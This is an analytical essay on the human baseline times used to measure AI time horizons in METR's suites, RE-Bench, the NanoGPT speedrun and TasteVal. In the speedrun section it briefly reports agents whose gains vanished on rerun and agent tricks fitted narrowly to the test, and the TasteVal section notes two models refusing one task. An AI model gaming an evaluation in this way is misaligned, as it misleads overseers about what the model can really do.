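The experiment covers only four issues, and the paper gives a single contractor time for each, so a long time could mean that the contractor was slow or that the issue would be slow for any outsider. The maintainers' times are also probably rounded, which could change the ratios considerably. If a "five-minute" fix took seven minutes, the ratio for Issue 1 would be under 12 instead of 16.

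Some of the flaws make the ratio too low. The contractor on Issue 8 spent 113 minutes and still handed in something the maintainers wouldn't merge without changes, so 5.5 is the ratio for an unfinished job. Failed attempts are a problem for any comparison of times. Epoch AI points out that METR's baseliners failed at about half of the one-hour tasks. If an outsider can't finish a job at all, there is no ratio to calculate, so a list of ratios will leave out the jobs where context helped most.

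Other differences probably make the ratio too high as a measure of context alone. An engineer who has to ask "What is bootstrapping again?" lacks some statistical skill as well as knowledge of the project. The maintainers had also been through METR's hiring process, which presumably favours people who are good at such work, as Albanie notes in his comment on the paper. An ordinary company's maintainers might have a smaller lead over good contractors. Kwa and colleagues think METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so the contractors may not have been weak by ordinary standards, but they could still have been less skilled than METR's staff.

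Differences in motivation could widen or narrow the gap between maintainers' and contractors' times. Maintainers are fixing a tool they rely on, and they know how much polish their colleagues expect. Contractors are in something like an exam, and may check everything twice or lose interest.

The ratio also depends on the kind of work. When both groups graded solutions, contractors took eight minutes per attempt on average and maintainers 3.5, a ratio of only 2.3. This second comparison has a practical side too. If it takes a maintainer 3.5 minutes to review an agent's fix and five minutes to write her own, the agent saves her very little even when it succeeds. (Kwa and colleagues add that easier issues were generally quicker to grade, so the saving on a simple fix might be somewhat larger.)

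A better experiment would separate skill from context by hiring two groups of equally skilled engineers, giving one group a few weeks on the project, and then timing both on new issues. Albanie asks for a similar study, comparing how long people take to learn a project with how long they then take on its tasks. Until such a study is done, the repository result is good evidence that outsiders can be many times slower on short fixes, but poor evidence for any fixed multiple, such as 5 or 18.

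### When the AI lacks context too

In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, tuesdaybornwhale argues that the time horizon isn't justified just because the agents and the contractors were both new to the project. Most software development depends heavily on context, so in this view what matters for automating programming jobs is how AI compares with people who have that context. METR reduced the context its tasks require, which makes the test fairer but less like the work. The critique proposes replacing the HCAST tasks with ones that need as much context as an average software job, and timing people who already have that context.

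The two sides are partly answering different questions. Contractors are a sensible comparison for what a model can do without prior knowledge of a project, but an employer who already has a maintainer needs to know how long the maintainer would take. To that employer, the agent's ignorance of the project is just one of the reasons it might fail. tuesdaybornwhale goes too far in concluding that METR measured the wrong thing altogether, since the contractor figure also applies directly to new projects and one-off jobs, where there is no maintainer to compare with.

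Albanie takes 10 as a rough value for the ratio and attributes it mainly to the time maintainers have already spent learning the project. He thinks agents won't lack this knowledge for long. Models can read a project's emails and chat threads much faster than staff can, but agents have mostly not had access to them, partly because they are stored in forms meant for people and partly because sharing them creates security risks. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". He expects economic pressure to remove these barriers and horizons to then rise, sharply at first and more smoothly later as additional material helps less. He sees no reason for models to stop at the level of a well-informed employee, since a model could in principle know the hundred most relevant repositories and 100,000 chat threads.

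Albanie's argument concerns the AI's success rate, while the time ratio compares two groups of people, so giving a model the project's history wouldn't change the ratio. The two can still be combined. If context multiplies the AI's horizon by *g*, and contractors take *r* times as long as maintainers, a 16-hour horizon becomes 16 × *g*/*r* hours in maintainers' time. With a ratio of 10, that is 1.6 hours if the AI gains nothing from context and 4.8 hours if its horizon triples. The model gets back to 16 hours of a maintainer's work only if it gains as much from context as people do, so that *g* equals *r*. Albanie expects AI to get at least most of the human benefit, and the whole disagreement depends on whether he is right.

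The repository experiment gives some reason for doubt, at least about models from 2024. Those agents could read the code and already knew the tools that puzzled the contractors, yet they struggled to fit their changes into the larger codebase. They had access to the information but couldn't always use it. Later models may use it far better. The prediction market Albanie opened on the next doubling resolved to "yes" after METR measured o3, but this gives his forecast little support. METR's suite consists of low-context tasks, so o3's result can't show that extra context caused the rise.

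An AI system that could carry out month-long tasks might also close the gap without anyone preparing the material, by learning a project much as a new employee does. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to complete their onboarding and produce value after about that long. On this view, missing context is a serious handicap for systems with time horizons of hours, but less of one as horizons approach a month.

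### Whether context matters less on long tasks

An outsider making a five-minute fix spends almost all of her time finding out where things are. On a month-long job, she learns the project once and uses that knowledge for the rest of the month. One estimate from an online forum is that a job that takes an insider one month would take a person without context about two months, or perhaps six in a very tricky field. For a substantial addition to a compiler, the estimated ratio of outsider to insider time is 2 to 4, or even close to 1 for some tasks. A ratio of 2 to 4 is one or two doublings, which take four to eight months at a rate of one doubling every four months. The estimate is an informed guess and isn't based on timed work.

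The repository times fit the idea of a start-up cost fairly well. The three five-minute issues took contractors 81 minutes on average, and the 20-minute issue took 113. A straight line through those points gives

contractor's time = 70 minutes + 2.1 × maintainer's time

On this line, a job that takes a contractor 16 hours takes a maintainer about seven, compared with 3.2 hours or 53 minutes if the measured ratios stayed constant. For very long jobs, the ratio of contractors' time to maintainers' time approaches 2.1. A model's horizon would also grow faster in maintainers' time than in contractors' time, but the difference would shrink as the horizon got longer. When the horizon doubles from two hours to four in contractors' time, it more than triples in maintainers' time, from 24 minutes to 81. When it doubles from eight hours to 16, it becomes only 2.2 times as long in maintainers' time.

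That line is unreliable because its slope depends on Issue 8, where the contractor didn't produce an acceptable fix. If the contractor had needed one more hour to finish it, the same calculation would give a long-run ratio of about 6. The first part of Issue 9, which took a maintainer nearly four hours, would have been the obvious check, but there is no contractor time for it.

METR's recordings of its baseliners show that people need time to get started even on self-contained tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people often spent a quarter to three quarters of a short task (5 to 15 minutes) reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That share should shrink as tasks get longer. But the baseliners also spent more than 25% of their time looking up things they had half forgotten, such as how to forward a network port, and such delays can recur throughout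 a long task.

Long projects may also need more context. A small fix touches one file, while a month's work may involve several parts of the system, past decisions that nobody wrote down, and colleagues who disagree about what they want. In that case, the outsider keeps spending time learning. Alternatively, the ratio may stay high for tasks of up to about a day, because people have no time to benefit from what they learn, and fall only for longer tasks. If so, the forum estimate for month-long work could be right while a ratio near 10 still applied to the horizons METR can measure now.

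To settle this, insiders and outsiders would both have to do the same long jobs. If the forum estimate is right, a job that takes an insider a month would take an outsider two to four, and timing one such pair would provide no more information than one row of the repository table. Rein told AXRP that long tasks are already harder to time because they need people with more specialised skills, who cost more and fail more often.

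## Failed attempts, pay and estimated times: disputes over METR's human data

People failed about half of their attempts at METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR ignores those failures when it works out how long a task takes. Suppose three engineers try the same task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in three, and the third stops after eight hours without a working solution. METR averages the two successful times and leaves out the eight-hour attempt, so it counts the task as about two and a half hours long.

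Critics object to this choice, to how METR recruited and paid its baseliners, and to its use of estimated human times for most of the longest tasks. Several of these objections imply that METR understates, rather than exaggerates, what AI can do.

### Counting failed attempts

Statisticians have a standard way to use an attempt like the third engineer's. Survival analysis, which is common in medical trials where some patients outlive the study, would treat it as evidence that the task takes her more than eight hours. The simplest version assumes that completion times are exponential, meaning that someone still at work has the same chance of finishing in the next hour however long she has already spent. The best estimate of the mean time is then the total hours worked divided by the number of successes:

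(2 + 3 + 8)/2 = 6.5 hours

An AI system that can do this task gets credit for 2.5 hours of human work if the human time excludes failed attempts, and for 6.5 hours if it includes them. Excluding failed attempts therefore makes AI systems look less capable.

Leaving out failed attempts shortens the estimated times by an amount that depends on the assumed distribution. The exponential distribution fits programming poorly because it makes the first few minutes the most likely time to finish. METR's March note on modelling assumptions instead uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve, and measures how widely those times spread. With that spread, the same three attempts give a typical time of about 4.2 hours. The geometric mean of the two successes, which is the average METR uses, is 2.4 hours. The correction is therefore a factor of 1.7, compared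 with 2.6 under the exponential assumption.

METR leaves out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. If the third engineer had misread the instructions, her eight hours would not show how long the work takes. But if she was slow and gave up, dropping her attempt removes someone who would have raised the average. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum analysis of METR's data, argues that the weaker performers would presumably have taken longer than the others if they had finished. On this view, METR's times describe its more successful engineers and are too short for the average engineer it hired.

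ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis restores the failed attempts, which raises horizons by 28–47%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on version 1.1 would become 6.8 to 7.8 hours. The reanalysis also accounts for the small number of attempts per task and for the tasks whose human times are guesses, which widens the confidence intervals by only 14%, presumably because the choice of tasks had already made them wide.

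### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR's formula gives a 50% horizon for people as well as AI systems, based on their success rates on tasks of different lengths. People can have a limited horizon even though the scale is made from their own working times, because METR takes those times only from successful attempts, while the success rate also counts failures.

Epoch AI cites a success rate of about half for METR's human baseliners on one-hour tasks, a figure from an appendix to the paper by Kwa and colleagues. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours on the original suite was already longer than the baseliners'. The baseliners' 50% horizon is therefore between one hour and a little over two.

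METR doesn't take this to mean that AI overtook skilled engineers in 2025, although that is the face-value reading. It explains in the appendix that many of the human failures seem to have had causes that don't apply to AI systems. Some people lacked the expertise a particular task required, which can happen to a skilled professional whose speciality is something else. Others gave up because they were interrupted or bored. METR's pay scheme also made it sensible to guess quickly, or to abandon a hard task for one with better expected earnings.

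Witkin sets out the scheme. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. One bonus, for succeeding, was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. Another, for succeeding faster than everyone else, was the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. For an engineer on $80 an hour and a task that takes people four hours on average, the pay works out as follows:

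| What the engineer does | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 1 hour | $80 | $80 |
| Succeeds in 2 hours, the fastest of all | $640 | $320 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours | $480 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 8 hours | $800 | $100 |
| Succeeds in 12 hours | $1,120 | $93 |

Witkin argues that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly, which would inflate METR's human times and make AI look more capable. The last three rows support this for an engineer who has no other work. But if other METR tasks are available, she earns more by leaving a task that would take her 12 hours and finding one she can finish at an ordinary pace. That would lower the human success rate, as METR says. It would also remove slow attempts from the recorded times, which would lower those times rather than inflate them as Witkin describes.

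So the pay could have made the human times longer or shorter, and only a second group paid under a different scheme would show which effect was larger. The human success rate, by contrast, is probably too low because people had a reason to stop trying, so using it as the standard for AI could overstate what AI can do.

### Judging AI by human reliability

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does use it as the standard. The paper measures the longest tasks on which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's baseliners, instead of using a fixed success rate such as 50%. This limit is where the AI's fitted curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5 it was 4.5 hours. Across successive models it doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

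There is a decent argument for this, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. The human curve gives a success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long tasks, though the second figure requires extending the curve far beyond anything METR tested. If human engineers fall short of 50% on such tasks, it isn't obvious why AI should have to reach 50% to match them. A fixed threshold also leaves it unclear how long a time horizon would count as human-level.

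The trouble is that the crossing point can be wildly unstable. Two of METR's curves, one with horizon *h*₁ and slope *b*₁ and the other with *h*₂ and *b*₂, cross at the task length *t* for which

log t = (b₁ log h₁ − b₂ log h₂)/(b₁ − b₂)

If the slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and *t* can take almost any value. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope roughly matched that of the baseliners. The resulting horizon, over 800,000 years, gave a forum discussion its title, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*.

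A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on the human results. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite and a slope of about 0.58. If the human horizon is 90 minutes, which is within the range above, and people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks, as in the forum analysis, then the human slope is about 0.53 and the curves cross at a task length of well over a century. If better-motivated people would have succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks and done no better on one-minute tasks, their slope would be 0.35 and the curves would cross at about 48 minutes, with no change in Opus 4.5's results.

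In the forum discussion, the method's defender concedes that the horizons are "quite sensitive to the baselines" and that METR needs better ones, but argues that different baselines would hardly change the date when AI reaches human level. In the original analysis, AI was projected to overtake humans at all task lengths on 2 September 2026, based on METR's measured baseline. The projected date became 28 December 2026 if people really succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed on 80%.

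Those dates are close together mainly because the analysis fits a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Even a much higher human standard would therefore be reached only a few months later. With an exponential trend, AI would never pass people on tasks of every length. The hyperbola fit the data far better in the analysis's own comparison, but that comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by the analysis's own account, the result depends on which models are included. The evidence better supports the analysis's more modest conclusion that a horizon at a fixed success rate is a poor guide to when AI will match people.

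### Witkin on METR's sample

Witkin's broader objection is that it is unscientific to generalise about software engineers from a few baseliners who all came from one social network. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks on average. Witkin says each task in the original time-horizon suite had around three human times, many of them from the same people.

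Having few people per task mostly causes random error. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging three successes narrows this to a factor of about 1.8, so a task that METR rates at four hours could easily be a two-hour or a seven-hour one. Over about two hundred tasks, many of the errors cancel. METR's staff replied to their critics in January 2026 that adding independent noise to the human times had hardly changed the results. They also said that building tasks and timing people was so expensive that they had done only as much as a robust trend required. They admitted that the data were too thin for some finer analyses and that this worried them more as models neared the top of the suite.

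Recruiting through a network creates a bias that averaging won't remove, because everyone in the sample shares it. But it isn't clear that this bias makes AI look more capable than it is. People whom METR's staff know professionally are probably better than the average software engineer, as Kwa and colleagues also think, and they probably work faster. METR's times would then be too short for an average engineer, and the horizons would understate AI's ability relative to that engineer. Witkin is right that METR can't say how long a typical engineer would take, which makes the horizons uncertain but gives little reason to think they are too high.

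METR's defenders have also pointed to its comparison with other kinds of work, where horizons on many benchmarks rise in a similar way. In a comment on Transformer, the site that published his article, Witkin answers that these benchmarks don't provide independent support, because many of their human times are annotators' guesses, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. His point about independence is fair, but guesses that are all too high or all too low by the same factor can't produce a rising trend. The errors would have to grow with the length of the task.

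Two of Witkin's other criticisms concern the tasks rather than the people. No model in the original study exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the longer tasks, which METR considers closer to real work. And METR says that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which may have been in models' training data. In its March note, METR later tested part of the second criticism by removing the tasks it had published itself, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the removed tasks included the RE-Bench tasks, on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. The test doesn't fully answer Witkin, because METR published fewer tasks than the third that have public solutions.

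### Estimated times for the longest tasks

When nobody has tried a task, or nobody has succeeded, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with an expert's help. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times. In the original suite, METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Version 1.1 has 31 such tasks, and only 5 have measured times, so 84% have estimates. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% for the whole suite, which implies about 20% for tasks under eight hours.

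METR could check some of its estimates because its researchers had estimated the length of certain tasks before anyone completed them under timed conditions. In the March note's analysis, 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that METR puts at 16 hours might take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The check covers only tasks that somebody eventually finished, and estimates for tasks nobody has finished could well be less accurate.

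Random errors of this size tend to make horizons at the top of the scale too long. If ten tasks all take eight hours but their estimates range from two hours to 32, the task with the 32-hour estimate looks longest because someone overestimated it, and a model that completes it appears to have done 32 hours of work. For the same reason, the March note concludes that most of the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR's figures, and that the best models' 50% horizons are probably too high.

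The note tries two corrections. One caps task lengths at eight hours, which lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some models' horizons still exceed eight hours, so a few gross overestimates of task length can't fully explain the long horizons.

The other method is called SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"). Since METR can't remove the noise from its human times, it adds more, refits the curves and records how much the horizons rise. It then extrapolates back to zero noise. If doubling the variance of the noise raises a horizon by 43%, for example, removing the original noise should lower it by 30%, because 1/1.43 is 0.7. The note estimates a reduction of about 30% for the best models, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours to 8.4, with a plausible range of about 5 to 12. The 80% horizons, however, should perhaps be 20% longer.

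SIMEX assumes that the recorded times scatter around the true ones, a pattern statisticians call classical error. Estimated times may instead have Berkson error, where the true times scatter around the recorded ones. For example, a researcher who has no idea whether a task takes six hours or 20 may write down a typical figure for tasks of that kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's records of individual runs, finds that classical error in the human times inflates its results, while Berkson error leaves them unchanged. Its results concern how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, not the time horizon, but the distinction probably matters for horizons as well. The more METR's estimators relied on typical figures, the less of that 30% reduction is needed.

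According to Newsroom America, the enlarged suite of November 2026 also combines human testers' times with estimates for some of its longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix.

Timing people on tasks this long is so expensive that estimates are hard to avoid. At HCAST's hourly rates, a single 40-hour attempt costs $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses. If one attempt in five succeeds, roughly the human rate on 16-hour tasks, timing three successful attempts at one task could cost $30,000 to $60,000.

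### Whether these errors change the trend

The doubling time is much less sensitive to the human data than the horizons are, but ErnestScribbler names one bias that can't be tested with the published data and asks METR for the records that would settle it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and progress is faster than METR reports. Suppose average engineers set the times for one-hour tasks, and engineers who are twice as fast set the times for eight-hour tasks. If the horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, it appears to have doubled three times, once every four months. But the average engineers would take 16 hours on those eight-hour tasks, so by their times the horizon doubled four times, once every three months.

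Leaving out failed attempts probably has a similar effect, even when nobody assigns tasks by ability. Nearly everyone succeeds on the shortest tasks, so the times for those tasks represent the whole group. Only about one attempt in five succeeds on a 16-hour task, and the people who succeed are likely to be among the best.

The newest tasks are so long that only the latest models can do them, so errors in their estimated times could distort the recent trend in either direction. Suppose the best horizon rises from 10 hours to 40 in about seven months. It has then doubled twice, at the 3.6-month rate that press reports gave in November 2026. But if the tasks estimated at 40 hours really take people 20, the horizon has doubled only once, and the doubling time is about seven months, close to the long-run figure.

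Better statistics can make fuller use of the human times METR has, but they can't make up for missing ones. METR's usual method treats a task's difficulty for AI as fully determined by human time. Nguyen and Fithian treat human time as an imperfect predictor, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can be similarly hard or easy. They find that human time predicts difficulty well overall. They also point out that METR doesn't use release dates to fit the horizons, and they don't dispute the exponential growth that appears when METR plots horizons against release dates.

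*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of version 1.1, fits four reasonable models of progress that describe the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. More accurate human times for the longest tasks might help distinguish between them, because the newest AI models' time horizons fall in that range.

The table gives the likely direction and size of each problem. "Too short" means that the published 50% horizon understates the AI system.

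| Feature of the human data | Published 50% horizon | Size |
|---|---|---|
| METR leaves out failed attempts | Too short | Counting them adds 28–47% (ErnestScribbler) |
| Human times for long tasks are noisy | Too long for the best models | About 30% lower without the noise, possibly 0–60% (METR) |
| All human times are too high or too low together | Either | A factor of 2.3 for an error as large as the usual difference between people (ErnestScribbler) |
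| Most of the longest tasks have estimated times | Either | 80% of estimates are within a factor of four (METR) |
| METR recruited through its own network | Probably too short, relative to an average engineer | Unknown |
| Hourly pay with bonuses for speed and success | Either | Unknown |
| Stronger people may have done the harder tasks | Too short for recent models, with progress understated | Untested |

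The two corrections whose direction and rough size are known nearly cancel. Counting failed attempts would multiply Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 1.28 to 1.47, and removing the noise would multiply it by about 0.7. Together they give a horizon of 10.8 to 12.3 hours, though the noise correction is so uncertain that the result could be anywhere from 6 to 18 hours. Even that threefold range is smaller than the gap between contractors and maintainers, whose times on METR's repository issues differed by a factor of 5 to 18, and none of these corrections adjusts for that gap.

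## Research engineering against experts: RE-Bench, the NanoGPT speedrun and TasteVal

Some evaluations, unlike METR's time horizon, give people and AI systems the same budget and compare how far each gets. Three of them cover research engineering, the work of making machine-learning systems faster, cheaper or more accurate. Their human participants differ in how much they knew beforehand. RE-Bench's experts were new to its problems, METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun relies on people who had worked on the project for months, and TasteVal paid specialists to read up on the field before they began.

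### RE-Bench and the time people need to get oriented

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, is the set of seven machine-learning problems that METR later included in its time-horizon suite. Human experts worked on the problems for eight hours at a time. Each solution earns a score on a continuous scale instead of a pass or a fail, so improvements are rewarded. One problem may measure seconds and another prediction error, so researchers have to put the scores on a common scale before averaging them. They usually set a weak starting solution at 0 and a strong solution at 1.

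The AI agents of 2024 scored higher than the experts when both had little time, but lower when both had a lot. In its July post on what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) cites RE-Bench and PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating research papers, as examples of this crossover. It also notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. A comparison at a single time limit shows who is ahead only at that limit, and a different limit might have reversed the result.

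Part of the crossover probably comes from the time people need to get oriented. Before improving anything, someone new to a problem has to read the instructions, look through the code, work out how the scoring works and wait for a first result. An agent can read the same files in minutes, though it may understand them less well. If orientation takes a person an hour, it uses half of a two-hour budget but only an eighth of an eight-hour one.

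Suppose a person gains 10 points per hour of actual work, while an agent gets 30 points almost at once and then 5 more per hour.

| Budget | Agent | Person who needs an hour to get oriented | Person who already knows the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 hours | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 8 hours | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 16 hours | 110 | 150 | 160 |

At two hours the agent has four times the newcomer's score and twice the insider's. The newcomer catches up after eight hours and the insider after six, so one hour of orientation moves the crossover by two hours. If a person gains *s* points per hour and the agent gains *a*, each hour of orientation moves the crossover by *s*/(*s* − *a*) hours. If the agent gained 8 points per hour instead of 5, the shift would be five hours. Real scores level off, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that orientation matters more for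 the crossover as agents get better at using long budgets.

RE-Bench's experts could use language models while they worked, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post on another set of machine-learning tasks. This presumably helped them get more done.

RE-Bench's results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 do very well on its problems.

### The NanoGPT speedrun and its insiders

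The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One early record introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training that was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

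This makes the speedrun a harder test than a fresh benchmark problem. Skilled people have already found the easy improvements, and the most active contributors are high-context experts who know the code, the earlier attempts and one another.

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. METR models human progress as a straight line, with every $2,500 of labour cutting training time by another 1%. The agent's progress is a curve that climbs quickly and then flattens, and the horizon is where the curve meets the line. If an agent's horizon is $3,300, both the agent and people would cut training time by about 1.3% (3,300/2,500) by spending that amount.

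METR started six AI models from record 78, with a training time of about 85.6 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents had 32 graphics processors, and experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest real speedup, at about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

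Even those figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The human records had passed the project's review, whereas METR counted any agent gain that held up in a rerun. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes fit to merge. He rejected tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, because they were too closely fitted to this one test. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one", but described the agents' work as mostly tinkering with settings.

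The agents were also at a disadvantage because Record 78 already included some AI-generated improvements, possibly including some that the agents might have found themselves. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents had continuous access to all those processors and ran many unnecessary experiments. A cheaper setup would shift the agents' curves to the left, but METR doubts it would raise the maximum speedup much.

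In the speedrun, agents were ahead of people at small budgets and behind them at larger ones, even though those people already knew the task. This suggests that people's slow starts aren't the only cause of the similar crossover on RE-Bench. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then have little left to find, so running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. People start more slowly but can go on to make improvements that agents can't.

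The horizon is also higher than the budget a sensible buyer would give the agent. In a hypothetical case, an agent spends $1,500 on its first 1% and another $1,800 on the next 0.3%. At METR's rate, people would have charged $2,500 for the first part and about $800 for the second. The horizon is $3,300, but the buyer saves the most, about $1,000, by stopping the agent after $1,500 and hiring people for the rest. METR calls this second measure the cost saving.

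The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out the newest models at the time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also measured only agents working alone, so it provides little evidence of how much they speed up the people who use them.

### How reliable the $2,500 is

METR estimated the cost of human work from two sources. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together had cut training time by 9.8%. They remembered spending 5 to 40 hours on each record and about 140 hours in all, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code, the discussion and the logs, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. Its total for the six records was too low by a factor of 1.58, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 and got about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an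 hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The correction factor comes from six numbers recalled from memory, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. Applying this interval to the model's 10-hour estimate gives about $1,600 to $3,900 for each 1%. The model's estimates for individual records were also poor. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting for a small change that the model estimated at about seven hours.

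METR's estimate leaves out some human work. One contributor estimated that he spent roughly 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations about the speedrun, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. If all six records had needed that much extra, each 1% would have taken about 31 hours, or $4,700. (Elsewhere in the post METR describes what seems to be the same work as "several days", which would change the estimate far less.) METR also leaves out people who tried and never set a record. Omitting the two contributors' computing costs makes little difference. They spent $3,000 to $4,000 each across about 25 records, which is around $300 per record, compared with some $3,600 of labour.

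These uncertainties affect the horizon by more than one might expect. METR recalculated it for two other human costs:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost 40% of what METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon is 27 times shorter. The steeper human line meets the agent's curve near its start, where a small change in slope moves the crossing a long way. At the other end, the curve is nearly flat, so the horizon grows roughly in proportion to the human cost. The $14,400 figure is more than any agent was allowed to spend, and presumably depends on Opus 4.8 finding little more with a larger budget. METR argues that the ranking of models stays the same under such changes, but this is only roughly true, because the two leading models swap places at $1,000.

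METR's horizon is also shorter because it compared the agents with insiders. The contributor with 18 records needed about 70 hours for his first one, mostly to learn NanoGPT and the submission process. That record can't be among the six in METR's estimate, because none of those took more than 40 hours. At $150 an hour, 70 hours cost $10,500. If METR had compared the agents with a newcomer who spent that much before making any progress and then worked at the usual rate, matching Opus 4.8's gain of about 1.4% would have cost the newcomer $10,500 plus $3,600. The agent would have stayed ahead until about $14,000 instead of $3,300, even though its own results were the same.

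An eight-hour test would have ended long before this contributor became familiar with the task. His latest record took him ten minutes, but he calls that unrepresentative. After the initial learning period, experience apparently didn't make new records quicker to find. Both contributors said their tools and intuition had improved but fewer ideas remained, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

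### TasteVal's experts

*TasteVal*, published in autumn 2026 by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, measures how well people and AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It has eight new tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so programming speed matters much less than in RE-Bench.

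The 24 baseliners had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The researchers paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review, while they knew only the outline of the problem. They were still low-context professionals in the terms used for METR's baseliners, since nobody had worked on these particular tasks before, but they started with fresh knowledge of the methods that might work.

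Each attempt was allowed 40 hours on one H100 processor, and time when the processor was idle did not count. A person could read and think between experiments without using any of those hours, up to a limit of 120 hours that no human attempt reached. The median baseliner worked for 67 hours. Learning the task therefore took some of the baseliners' own time but almost none of the 40 processor hours on which the comparison depends.

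People did need some orientation. A monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or that told the programming AI how to write its code. People had an average of 5.6 experiments rejected per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the human rejections were for vagueness. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten processor hours than in the first ten. On a benchmark that penalized rejected experiments, the rejections people received while learning would have lowered their scores.

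TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier. If the experts need 40 processor hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only final scores, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. Each model attempted each of the eight tasks six times, except that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task.

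| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 |
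| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

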